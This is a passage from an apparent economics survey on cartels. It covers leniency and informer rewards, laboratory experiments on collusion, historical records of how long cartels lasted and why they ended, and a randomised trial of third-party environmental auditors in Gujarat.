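Leniency also makes betrayal more attractive. A firm that plans to undercut its partners can report them in the same round and escape its own fine. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, studied this effect and compared it with paying informers outright. They assume that firms cannot collude without communicating, that communication leaves evidence for one round, and that an audit during that round always finds it.

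Suppose the authority has a 10 per cent chance of auditing the soft-drink makers in each round, and the fine is again 5 million. Each colluding firm then faces an expected fine of half a million per round. If either firm defects, both compete from then on. The critical discount factor depends on what the authority offers a firm that informs.

| Policy | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.67 |
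| Audits and fines | 0.80 |
| Audits, with no fine for an informer | 0.83 |
| Audits, with a reward of 5 million for an informer | 0.94 |

Cancelling the fine has little effect, since a defector would probably have escaped it anyway. A reward has a much larger effect, and the authority can finance it from the other firm's fine. But very patient firms have more to lose by ending the cartel, so they need larger rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 2 million is enough, while at 0.99 it would have to be 47 million.

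Giancarlo Spagnolo reached a more optimistic conclusion in a 2003 model. As Aubert and colleagues summarise it, the authority should reward only the first firm to report, with the sum of the fines the others owe. If the maximum fine is high enough, this deters all cartels at no cost, because the authority never has to pay the reward. Spagnolo also found that even just reducing the fine for a firm that reports always makes a collusive agreement riskier. A member who doubts its partners then has more reason to report before they do, much as a hunter who doubts the others goes after a hare.

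Rewards can also backfire. If the reward equalled the other firm's fine, the soft-drink makers could keep colluding and choose at random which of them reports in each round. The one that reports would receive 5 million and the other would pay 5 million, so on average enforcement would cost them nothing. If the authority kept paying, the critical discount factor would fall back to 0.67, its level with no authority. Aubert and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because executives would risk prison and an authority would soon notice that firms in the same industry kept reporting each other. Their model therefore assumes that the authority watches an industry closely after the first report. The danger is greatest when there are few firms, since in a larger cartel each report leaves more members paying fines.

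Aubert and colleagues argue that rewarding employees can be more effective. Suppose five people in each soft-drink firm know about the cartel, each stays for a single round, and the authority offers 50,000 dollars to the first to report it. Each firm then has to pay each of them at least that much to keep quiet, a total of at least 250,000 dollars a round. These payments raise the critical discount factor from 0.80 to 0.89 without any leniency for firms. If ten people in each firm knew, the payments would use up the whole profit from colluding.

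Leniency strengthens the effect, because a firm that undercuts its partner can then report the cartel itself and avoid both the fine and the payments to its staff. With five informed employees, the critical discount factor rises further, to 0.92. When employees stay with the firm for life, it can keep them from reporting with a small regular bonus, and rewards for employees affect whether the cartel holds only if firms can also obtain leniency.

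Under the American Civil False Claims Act, people who expose fraud in government contracts receive a share of what the government recovers. Applying the same approach to cartels would have drawbacks. Firms sometimes exchange information for legitimate reasons, such as learning how demand is changing, and they may stop if an employee could pass off the records as evidence of price-fixing. They may also avoid replacing staff, because they would have to pay each new person who learns of a cartel to keep quiet. Aubert and colleagues regard that last drawback as partly welcome, since it makes collusion less profitable. They add that rewards give cartel members and their employees a reason to keep incriminating documents they would otherwise destroy.

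## Laboratory experiments with people

In a typical collusion experiment, students sit at separate computers and each runs an imaginary firm. They choose a price or an output in every round, a program plays the buyers, and the experimenter pays the students according to their profits. Because the experimenter sets the demand and the costs, he knows both the competitive benchmark and the price a monopolist would charge, and can score collusion against them. Sellers score 0 per cent at the benchmark and 100 per cent at the monopoly price. A negative score means the outcome was more competitive than the benchmark.

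### Two, three or four sellers

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) studied markets of two to five sellers who chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds and could not talk to each other. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) scored 26 of these markets on the scale above. Markets with two sellers scored 40 per cent, and those with three or four scored below 7 per cent. Markets with five sellers produced so much that the price fell below the benchmark.

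Other experiments had similar results for markets with two and four sellers. Horstmann found six experiments, including this one, that compared markets of those sizes without communication. Two sellers scored 32 per cent on average, and four scored 2 per cent. Four sellers scored no more than 8 per cent in any of the six.

Repeated play with the same partner seems to help pairs collude. *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies* (Orzen, 2007) studied a market in which some buyers never compare prices. In theory, sellers who play a single round charge more when there are more of them, because each has less chance of winning the buyers who do compare and so relies more on those who don't. Players behaved this way when the computer gave them new partners every round. When they kept the same partners, pairs charged substantially more than pairs whose partners changed, while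 groups of four charged about the same either way. The predicted effect disappeared, and by the end prices were lower with four sellers than with two.

Perhaps 25 rounds are too few for strangers to learn to collude. Friedman and colleagues (2015) let people play for 1,200 rounds and found that markets of two and three sellers started out very competitive but slowly became collusive. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with 36 people in six markets of two and six markets of four. Each round lasted four seconds. The players did not know how profits depended on output, but they could see everyone's output and profits. Players in this position tend to copy the most successful rival, who often produces the most, and this drives the price down.

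Three of the six pairs eventually sustained the monopoly output, and the other three settled near the competitive benchmark. In theory, the pairs should not have colluded, because the screen showed how many rounds were left. None of the groups of four colluded for long. One came close after about 800 rounds and then drifted back. Over the last 400 rounds, sellers in groups of four earned an average of 222 points a round, compared with 392 at the competitive benchmark and 613 under full collusion.

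The evidence on three sellers is less clear. Horstmann's thesis found no significant difference in collusion between three sellers and four, but only three of the earlier experiments had included both. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) pooled earlier studies and added two new experiments with 368 participants. It concluded that collusion falls at each step from two to three to four sellers, whether the sellers set prices or quantities.

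Three sellers can also do much better than Huck and colleagues' experiment suggests. In another experiment in the thesis, groups in Karlsruhe sold slightly different products for 60 rounds and saw each rival's price, sales and profit. In the rounds between the opening and closing ones, groups of three scored 66 per cent on average when they set prices and 47 per cent when they set quantities, compared with 86 and 67 per cent for pairs. Scores varied widely between groups. So silent collusion probably doesn't stop working at a fixed number of sellers, though two do better than three in nearly every comparison.

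### Is it the number or the incentive?

Adding a seller to a market gives the others one more person to coordinate with. It also changes their incentives, because each member's share of the collusive profit shrinks. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to separate these two effects with 360 participants in France, who played for 20 rounds.

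In the ordinary version of the quantity-setting game, the number of sellers had its usual effect. Two sellers produced 2 per cent more than the competitive benchmark, and four produced 30 per cent more. In the other version, a seller's price depended on the average output of its rivals instead of their total output. The profits from colluding, competing and cheating were therefore the same whether a market had two, three or four sellers. In this version, the number of sellers had no significant effect on average output or profit.

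Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that competition authorities should look at incentives more than at the number of firms. Their result fits the theory, in which the critical discount factor rises with the number of sellers because each has a smaller share to lose. It gives less support to the hope that large numbers alone will prevent collusion. If a group can grow without reducing each member's share, its size may matter much less.

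But average output in the second version was within 2 per cent of the competitive benchmark at every market size, so there was little collusion for a larger group to undermine. Players in pairs still chose collusive outputs more often, in an average of 5.8 of the 20 rounds, compared with 4.1 in groups of three and 3.0 in groups of four. Pairs also made more very competitive choices, which is why average output was about the same across group sizes.

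### Patience and trust

Experimenters can end the game at random to control how much future rounds matter, since they can't make players more patient. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, a player should value the future as if the discount factor were 0.9.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) surveys experiments that used this method with the prisoner's dilemma. People cooperate more when the discount factor is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. But a discount factor just above that level is usually not enough to make cooperation common. Cooperating must also be the better choice for a player who is unsure what their partner will do.

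The two soft-drink makers show the difference. Suppose each seller considers only two plans. He can charge the high price until his rival undercuts him and the low price from then on, or he can always charge the low price. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first plan is worth 100 million dollars against a rival who also follows it, and the second is worth 93 million. Against a rival who always charges the low price, the first plan is worth 88 million and the second 90 million. Choosing the first plan therefore gains the seller 7 million if his rival has chosen it too and loses him 2 million if not, so he should choose it if he thinks there is at least a 22 per cent chance that his rival has.

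| Discount factor | How sure a seller must be of his rival |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.70 | 86% |
| 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 22% |

Collusion is an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least about 0.67, but a seller who thinks his rival is equally likely to collude or compete does better by colluding only when it reaches 0.80. The surveyed experiments suggest that the 0.80 threshold predicts people's behaviour better. The critical discount factors in the earlier sections are therefore minimum requirements, and groups that barely meet them will often fail to collude.

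Faster reactions should help colluders, as patience does. Horstmann tested this in Karlsruhe with 240 students in markets of two or three. Some played in rounds, while others could change their price or output at any moment over roughly half an hour. Collusion was 4 to 20 percentage points lower among students who could react at once, depending on the measure. This contradicted both the theory and earlier experiments with simpler games, and Horstmann could not say why. He suggested that future experiments vary the length and number of rounds separately.

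### Failing to coordinate without any temptation

Groups can fail to coordinate even when nobody has a reason to cheat. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) asked people to choose a number from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, they each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, they each earned 70 cents. But someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 earned 10 cents.

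The best equilibrium for everyone is for all players to choose 7. But in groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number dropped to 1 within a few rounds, and by the tenth and last round most people were choosing 1. Pairs who stayed together nearly always reached 7. Each player in a pair has to trust only one other person, and can show that person what to do by choosing 7 for a few rounds. In a group of 15, one cautious player is enough to lower the result for the other 14.

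This is an extreme case, because the outcome depends entirely on the least cooperative member. It is closer to a cartel in which each member could supply the whole market than to one in which members have limited capacity.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas found a different coordination effect by accident. To keep round numbers from influencing the players, they labelled the possible outputs from 0 to 16 and reversed the order for half the participants. Many people still picked 10, which stood for an output above the competitive benchmark under one labelling and below it under the other. Reversing the labels changed average output by about 9 per cent of the benchmark, more than changing the number of sellers did. Schelling's focal points can thus move a group towards restraint or away from it for reasons unrelated to profit.

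### What talk adds

The members of a cartel usually solve this problem by talking. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, measured how much talking helps in an experiment with 168 students in Exeter. The students played sellers with no costs, and a program played 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit. Whoever charged the lowest price served every buyer. In the main part of the experiment, the sellers played 29 rounds without communicating. Then, for another 24 rounds, they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each decision. There were six markets of each size.

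The table gives the average price of goods sold, excluding the first five rounds. According to the instructions, after round 20 of each part there was a 5 in 6 chance of another round, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.83.

| Sellers | Critical discount factor | Price without talk | Price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
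| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Talk between sellers raised the price in all 24 markets. Their messages were not binding, so a seller could still undercut the others right after promising not to.

The formula makes wrong predictions in both directions here. Groups of four sellers were patient enough to collude, but without talk they hardly raised the price. Groups of eight had no collusive equilibrium, yet with talk they sold at 99 or 100 in 36 per cent of rounds. By the last five rounds, however, their average price had dropped to 39, compared with 91 for pairs. An hour in a laboratory may be too short to show whether talk can sustain collusion in a large group or only delays its collapse.

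Large groups also found it harder to restore the price after it fell. Once the price had dropped below 99, the chance that it would return to 100 in the next round was 19 per cent in markets with two sellers and 1 per cent in markets with eight, although the eight sellers could discuss the problem every time.

Letting sellers talk raised the price most in markets of four, by 75, compared with 43 for pairs and 54 for groups of eight. Pairs gained less because they already colluded fairly well without talking. Fonseca and Normann say the gain rises and then falls as the number of sellers grows, but only the difference between two and four sellers came close to statistical significance.

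The pattern also depends on the kind of market. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran a similar experiment in Düsseldorf, in which 180 people chose quantities in markets of two, four or six sellers. Without talk, only pairs restricted their output. With talk, the number of sellers made no significant difference, so the gain from talking kept growing with the size of the group, though by less each time. One reason is that larger groups of quantity-setters gain more from colluding. Moving from ordinary competition to full collusion would raise their joint profit by 272 points a round for two sellers, 882 for four and 1,250 for six. Price-setters earn practically nothing under competition whatever their number, so full collusion is worth the same to a group of any size.

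Colluders may be able to keep prices high after they stop talking. Fonseca and Normann reversed the order for six more markets of four sellers, who could talk in the first part but not in the second. Their price drifted down after the messages stopped, but it still averaged 67, compared with 6 in the markets of four that had not talked yet. In another six markets the sellers could never talk, and their price in the second part was also about 6, so practice alone does not explain the difference. If prices in real markets also stay high after the talking stops, an authority that ends a cartel's meetings will not immediately restore competition, and a court that treats the price after the cartel as competitive will underestimate the damage.

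Fonseca and colleagues describe an experiment by Harrington and others, published in 2016, that compared free conversation with price announcements, mainly among two or three sellers. Sellers who could talk freely charged close to the monopoly price. Those who could only announce prices, without committing to them, did slightly better than sellers who couldn't communicate, and only in markets with two sellers. This suggests that the public signals in Harrington's grey area between tacit and explicit collusion are a poor substitute for direct conversation.

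### Punishing one member

Sellers who compete by choosing how much to produce normally have to punish a cheat by raising their own output, which lowers the price and hurts every seller. In a large group, the innocent members bear most of the loss. They may also mistake the punishment for more cheating and raise their output in response.

Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among many firms*, compared markets of different sizes with and without a way for sellers to punish particular rivals. Without targeted punishment, collusion was easier in small groups, as other studies usually find. With it, sellers established and maintained collusion, and the effect was stronger in markets with more sellers. Roux and Thöni suggest that targeted punishment can reverse the rule that fewer firms collude more easily.

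This matches the condition in Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem that a group of three or more must be able to reward and punish its members individually. It also means that large size alone does not prevent a group from colluding. But the experimenters told participants who had cheated and gave them a way to punish that person. A real cartel has to identify the cheat itself and find its own means of punishment, such as selling cheaply in the cheat's home territory. If members can't tell who cheated, targeted punishment is useless.

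### Unequal sellers

In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* (2008), Fonseca and Normann studied markets with two or three sellers who set prices and had limited capacity. Prices were lower when capacities were unequal than when the same number of sellers had equal capacities. This agrees with the theory of unequal capacities.

Horstmann and colleagues also included unequal sellers and found that the number of sellers still mattered. Inequality and numbers therefore seem to be separate obstacles to collusion. However, these sellers could not talk, so they could not negotiate the unequal shares that theory says may hold a cartel of unequal sellers together. The experiments support the claim that differences between sellers hinder tacit collusion, but do not show how much those differences would hinder sellers who can bargain.

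### Informers and paired officials

In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni and colleagues let pairs of sellers decide whether to discuss prices, at the risk of a fine. Under fines without leniency, fewer pairs formed cartels than with no enforcement, but the cartels that did form charged higher prices. Sellers who reported their cartel had to pay the fine too, but some did so anyway to punish a partner who had undercut them, so the fine gave cartels a way to enforce their agreements.

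Leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. Players reported cartels systematically, and prices fell, only when informers received a reward. Rewards also have a much larger effect than leniency in Aubert and colleagues' model. The number of cartels is a poor measure of success, because buyers may pay more when fewer cartels form but the remaining ones work better.

Pairing officials has worked less well in the laboratory than Kofman and Lawarrée's theory of paired auditors might suggest. Many organisations follow the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve an important decision. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it in a bribery game and found more corruption when two officials decided together than when one decided alone. Arguments about their own profit dominated the officials' messages and crowded out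 concern for the people whom corruption would hurt, which may explain the result.

Schickora's experiment does not test Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme, in which auditors report separately, cannot talk, and earn a reward for exposing a colleague who lies. His officials discussed the bribe and decided jointly, so neither had a reason to betray the other. His result does show that a second official is no safeguard in itself, and may simply agree with the first unless the two report separately and are rewarded for honesty.

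### What students can show

Students in these experiments earned roughly 14 to 18 euros or pounds for an hour or two. Executives in a real cartel may have millions at stake and could go to prison. They also know their industry and may have dealt with the same rivals for years.

Some researchers have recruited managers to see whether experience matters. In an experiment by Waichman and colleagues (2014), managers and students chose quantities in markets of two and three. By Horstmann's calculations, neither group colluded on average without communication. Managers scored −5 per cent in pairs and −6 per cent in groups of three, and students scored −15 and −27 per cent. Fonseca and colleagues report that managers and students also behaved alike when they could talk freely, though managers restricted output more when they could send only ready-made messages. So students do not seem very unrepresentative,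 but we can't tell from this comparison how either group would behave when the stakes are high.

The samples also contain few independent observations, because players in the same market influence one another and statisticians therefore count each market as one observation. Fonseca and Normann's 48 students, in markets of eight, provide only six observations. Six are enough to detect the very large effect of talk, but not to settle finer questions such as whether talk helps four sellers more than six.

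Publication bias seems to be less of a problem. *Tacit Collusion*, a pooled analysis of this literature, finds little sign that journals favoured studies with the expected result, but cautions that laboratory markets are only analogous to real ones. Another pooled analysis, *How Much Collusion. A Meta-Analysis On Oligopoly Experiments*, covers more than 100 papers and some 700 different settings.

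Experiments are most useful for showing the direction of an effect. If talk raises prices in all 24 markets when little else changes, talk is almost certainly the cause. The levels measured in experiments are much less reliable. Fonseca and Normann warn that the incentive to form a cartel, which peaked at four firms in their experiment, may peak at a different number in other experiments or in real industries.

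Participants in laboratory markets also don't have to decide whether to break the law. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that both experiments and the European Commission's merger decisions link tacit collusion to pairs of fairly equal firms. The prosecuted cartels in their sample, however, had six members on average, and the members were often quite unequal. Fonseca and Normann's results suggest an explanation. Two sellers who can keep prices up without communicating have little reason to risk a fine by meeting, while four or six sellers may have to meet to keep prices up.

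## Records of real cartels and field studies of auditors

Cartels that meet leave records such as minutes, sales reports and court files. Economists have used these to study how long collusion lasts when millions are at stake, and what ends it. Field evidence on auditors is scarcer, but one large experiment in India tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit.

### How long cartels last

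The survey by Levenstein and Suslow covers cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. In the large samples, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, and about five years was typical. Individual cartels varied widely. Of 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted well over a decade. Makers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, colluded only from January to November 1990. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

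Five years is longer than many ordinary businesses last. About 62 per cent of American firms that entered a market between 1963 and 1982 had left it within five years.

It is often unclear when a cartel has ended. Steelmakers formed international cartels four times between 1926 and 1933, and two of these lasted six months or less. Economists would count one cartel if they regard the gaps as punishments, but four if they regard them as failures. Some cartels also survive on paper without much effect on prices. Reported price increases for the international cartels of the 1990s ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, but these figures come mostly from the trade press, and rising costs may explain part of the increases.

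### Which cartels get into the samples

The samples include cartels that prosecutors caught and legal cartels that left public records. Scholars chose the remaining cases one by one, often because the industry had a long or eventful history of collusion.

Samples of convicted cartels probably contain too few short-lived ones. Suppose half of all cartels would last one year if left alone and half would last ten, and an authority has a 10 per cent chance of catching any active cartel each year. It will catch 10 per cent of the short-lived cartels and 65 per cent of the long-lived ones, so long-lived cartels will make up 87 per cent of its cases.

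These samples may also contain too many large cartels, which may be easier to catch. The cartels' start and end dates are uncertain too, because most recent international cases ended in plea bargains, in which the government settled the official period of the cartel in private.

Data on legal cartels avoid the bias that prosecution causes, but members of these cartels could communicate openly and risked no fines. The longest average duration, ten years, comes from Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported. Legal cartels therefore show what colluders can achieve under favourable conditions, and may be a poor guide to those who have to hide.

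### What ended them

Economists since Stigler have expected secret cheating to be the main threat to cartels. Levenstein and Suslow compared this expectation with four samples of international cartels and 50 cartel episodes from 19 industries that scholars had studied in detail. The table gives the percentage of cartels that ended for each reason, omitting wars, government action and other outside causes. Some cartels in the third sample ended for more than one reason.

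| Sample | Cheating or disagreement | New entrants or substitute products |
|---|---|---|
| 23 cartels, 1819–1964 | 44 | 26 |
| 29 cartels, 1819–1964 | 59 | 41 |
| 54 cartels, 1888–1984 | 33 | 33 |
| 71 cartels, 1920–1939 | 24 | 16 |
| 50 episodes from case studies | about one-third | just over one-third |

Unlike the first four samples, the case studies separate cheating from disagreement. Only three of the 50 episodes ended because of cheating, while about a quarter ended because the members could not agree on terms. Bargaining often fails when conditions change, for example when a new producer wants a quota or one member grows and demands a larger share. The members may then start a price war even though nobody has secretly broken the old agreement.

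Levenstein and Suslow conclude that entry and bargaining problems end more cartels than cheating does. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers alone, because it rests largely on the case studies. It also depends on distinguishing members who cheated from members who openly rejected the terms, which can be hard for a historian working from partial records.

Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), supports their earlier findings. It examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Nearly 80 per cent ended when an authority intervened, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. Many of the others survived frequent cheating, but entry by outside producers was harder to survive. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up after Chinese producers increased their share of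 the market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993.

However, some of the cartels that an authority ended had already begun to fail. In February 2005, members of a wax cartel met in Hamburg and could not agree on prices. The next month, one member, Shell, applied to the European Commission for leniency. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under pressure over its part in a vitamin cartel, confessed to another in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because a large producer refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, which controlled its entire world market and was still profitable. Some cartels recorded as ended by an authority may therefore have ended because a member defected by reporting its partners.

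### How large cartels held together

The records of explicit cartels do not clearly support the theory that collusion becomes harder as the number of members grows. In a sample of American price-fixing cases that Richard Posner published in 1970, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of those with more than ten.

Trade associations explain much of this. Levenstein and Suslow found that an association or a government helped to run every international cartel of the 1990s with more than about half a dozen members. An association can collect sales figures from everyone, so a large cartel doesn't have to rely on each member noticing its own lost customers. But organisation did not always make a large cartel effective. An American beer cartel with more than 550 brewers lasted nine years from 1933, but it had price wars in every year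 studied.

The most thorough way to prevent cheating is a joint sales agency, which sells all the members' output, so they have no prices of their own to cut. Seven of the 19 industries in the case studies used one. Such an agency is too conspicuous for an illegal cartel, and none of the 81 convicted cartels had one. About 80 per cent of the convicted cartels exchanged information on prices, production or sales, and about the same share divided up territories or customers. If a vitamin maker is the only cartel member producing in Japan, its partners can check on it by reading Japanese export statistics.

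Members of many European cartels sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company that returned industry totals, so each member could work out its share without seeing the others' figures. Members of a cartel in insulated heating pipes had their auditors certify annual sales and then exchanged the certificates, which let them monitor one another.

Some cartels separated policy from daily business. In the citric acid cartel, senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", set the broad terms, and their subordinates, "the sherpas", compared monthly sales. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less, a side payment that looked like ordinary trade.

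Cartels also learned from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for about ten years, mostly without success, before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894. Their next cartel, formed in 1906, lasted 50 years. It is hard to measure how much organisation matters in general, because cartels with simple products and steady demand are easier to organise and would probably last longer anyway.

### The railroads and the sugar refiners

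The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads that began in 1879, is the cartel modern economists have studied most. In 1983 Robert Porter used its records to test the idea that price wars can hold a cartel together. He and others showed fairly conclusively that the railroads switched between collusive and competitive behaviour, but why they switched is less clear. Porter interpreted the price wars as punishments within a continuing cartel, while Paul MacAvoy had argued in 1965 that the cartel failed because it could not stop its members from cheating.

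Levenstein and Suslow count three episodes of collusion in this cartel, lasting 1.7 years on average, which makes it the least stable in their case studies. Customers learned to take advantage of the price wars, and grain brokers stored their goods in Chicago until the next price war. The best-known evidence for price wars as a form of discipline therefore comes from an unusually fragile cartel.

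In 2001, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the internal records of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners. The refiners met every week to settle questions their agreement had left open, and they added rules as members found new ways around the old ones. If one refiner accused another of cheating, the Institute heard the case much as a court would, and the accused could defend itself.

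The refiners did cheat, but outside the South their rivals either ignored a violation or matched it, and they did not return to full competition. This is nearly the opposite of Green and Porter's model, in which no firm cheats but price wars break out anyway.

Other cartels were similarly restrained. American steelmakers in the 1930s responded to unexpected drops in demand with brief periods of slightly stronger competition. Members of an international bromine cartel usually settled violations by negotiating a payment. Among the 81 convicted cartels, only 19 per cent ever punished anyone, while a third had a system for compensating members whose sales fell short.

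The cartels with compensation schemes were significantly less likely to break up, and those that retaliated were significantly more likely to. Retaliation may not be the cause, since a cartel already in trouble has more reason to retaliate. Practically all of the cartels also faced the threat of punishment, even where nobody carried it out. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with theories in which regular price wars keep a healthy cartel together.

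Why cartels tolerate small violations is another puzzle. In most models, a member that expects to get away with a little cheating will cheat at least that much, and so will the others. Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that the behaviour they observed is not an equilibrium in most of these models. Members may tolerate small violations because they cannot write a complete agreement and so treat many violations as disputes over its meaning.

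Few cartels ended because of cheating, but the temptation to cheat may still have been strong. If members had trusted one another, they would have had no reason to pay for certified sales figures and hold weekly meetings. The records suggest that cartels can often control this temptation if members can communicate and check what the others do. They provide much less evidence about sellers who can do neither.

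### Impatient members

The records better support the theory's prediction about patience. Among the 81 cartels, a breakup was more likely when a member was close to bankruptcy and so had little future profit to protect.

Changes in market interest rates, which affect all members at once, had no visible effect on those cartels. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow of more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high. The effect may have been easier to detect in this larger sample, which covers a longer period in which interest rates varied more.

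### Leniency in practice

In 1993 the United States strengthened its leniency programme, promising automatic immunity from criminal fines and prison to the first cartel member to come forward before an investigation began. The Department of Justice had received about one application a year under the old policy, and by 2005 it was receiving about two a month.

A rise in leniency applications does not show that there are fewer cartels. In a 2009 study of 20 years of American cartel cases, Nathan Miller tried to separate detection from deterrence. The number of discoveries rose soon after the leniency reform and then fell below its pre-reform level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The deterrent effect is an inference, since nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

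Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became significantly more likely to break up after 1995. The lysine cartel collapsed in 1995, after one of its executives, Mark Whitacre, cooperated with the FBI. The authorities began to pursue international cartels much harder at about the same time, so we cannot credit the result to leniency alone.

Cartels that ended with a leniency application had lasted 10.3 years on average, longer than the sample as a whole. Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang argue that when enforcement becomes stricter, the weakest cartels collapse at once, so the ones left for the authorities to discover tend to be the most durable. The average age of discovered cartels can therefore rise while the policy is succeeding, so the longer average doesn't necessarily mean that leniency works slowly.

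### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors usually charged about 24,000 rupees ($480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

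Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives. Their trial included all 473 plants that were subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants had to follow new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
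2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, chosen at random, on unannounced visits soon after the audits. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

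The other plants stayed under the old rules. Late in the trial, the colleges also back-checked some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. When auditors gave false readings, they tended to report figures slightly below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

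| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' compliance rate over the back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new ones, so the result does not seem to be explained by better auditors being more willing to work under the new rules.

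Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the control plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

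The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off as a penalty. Without such penalties, more truthful audits might not have reduced pollution at all.

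The trial can't show how much each rule contributed, because the plants received them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules work best together. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep getting work even if someone occasionally checked it. Random assignment would not help either if the fee were too low to pay for measurements. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, although the researchers did not randomise their timing.

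Two years may also be too short to show whether plants and assigned auditors would eventually learn to collude again. The auditors knew the trial would end, which could have made collusion less likely, because they had less time to set up secret arrangements, or more likely, because they had less reason to protect their place in the auditing scheme.

### Rotation and second audits

Tirole's argument that long relationships encourage collusion suggests that organisations should change auditors regularly. Gujarat already barred auditing firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, but false reporting was widespread because a plant that had to replace one lenient auditor could hire another. An auditor could also expect leniency towards one plant to attract business from others. Rotation cannot do much if the company being audited chooses the replacement, but Gujarat's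 experience does not show that rotation is useless, because there was no comparison group without the limit.

Rotation has also met political resistance. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, supported requiring it for auditors of public companies, but Congress did not include it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

A back-check is a second audit of the same plant. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks had no financial ties to these plants, because they belonged to a separate class of auditors that was not allowed to do the plants' regular audits. The trial therefore supports random checks by independent outsiders, as in Kofman and Lawarrée's earlier scheme. It did not test whether joint audits by two bribable auditors would work as well.

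### Why a firm's reputation may not restrain its partners

Companies in most countries still hire and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In *The auditing game*, Ehrmann and Prinz (2023) dispute the usual defence of this arrangement, that a large auditing firm would not risk its reputation for one client. They argue that an individual partner carries out the audit, and one important client may be that partner's whole business. She may lose the client and all future fees if she finds serious problems, while her colleagues share the damage to the firm's name if she misses them.

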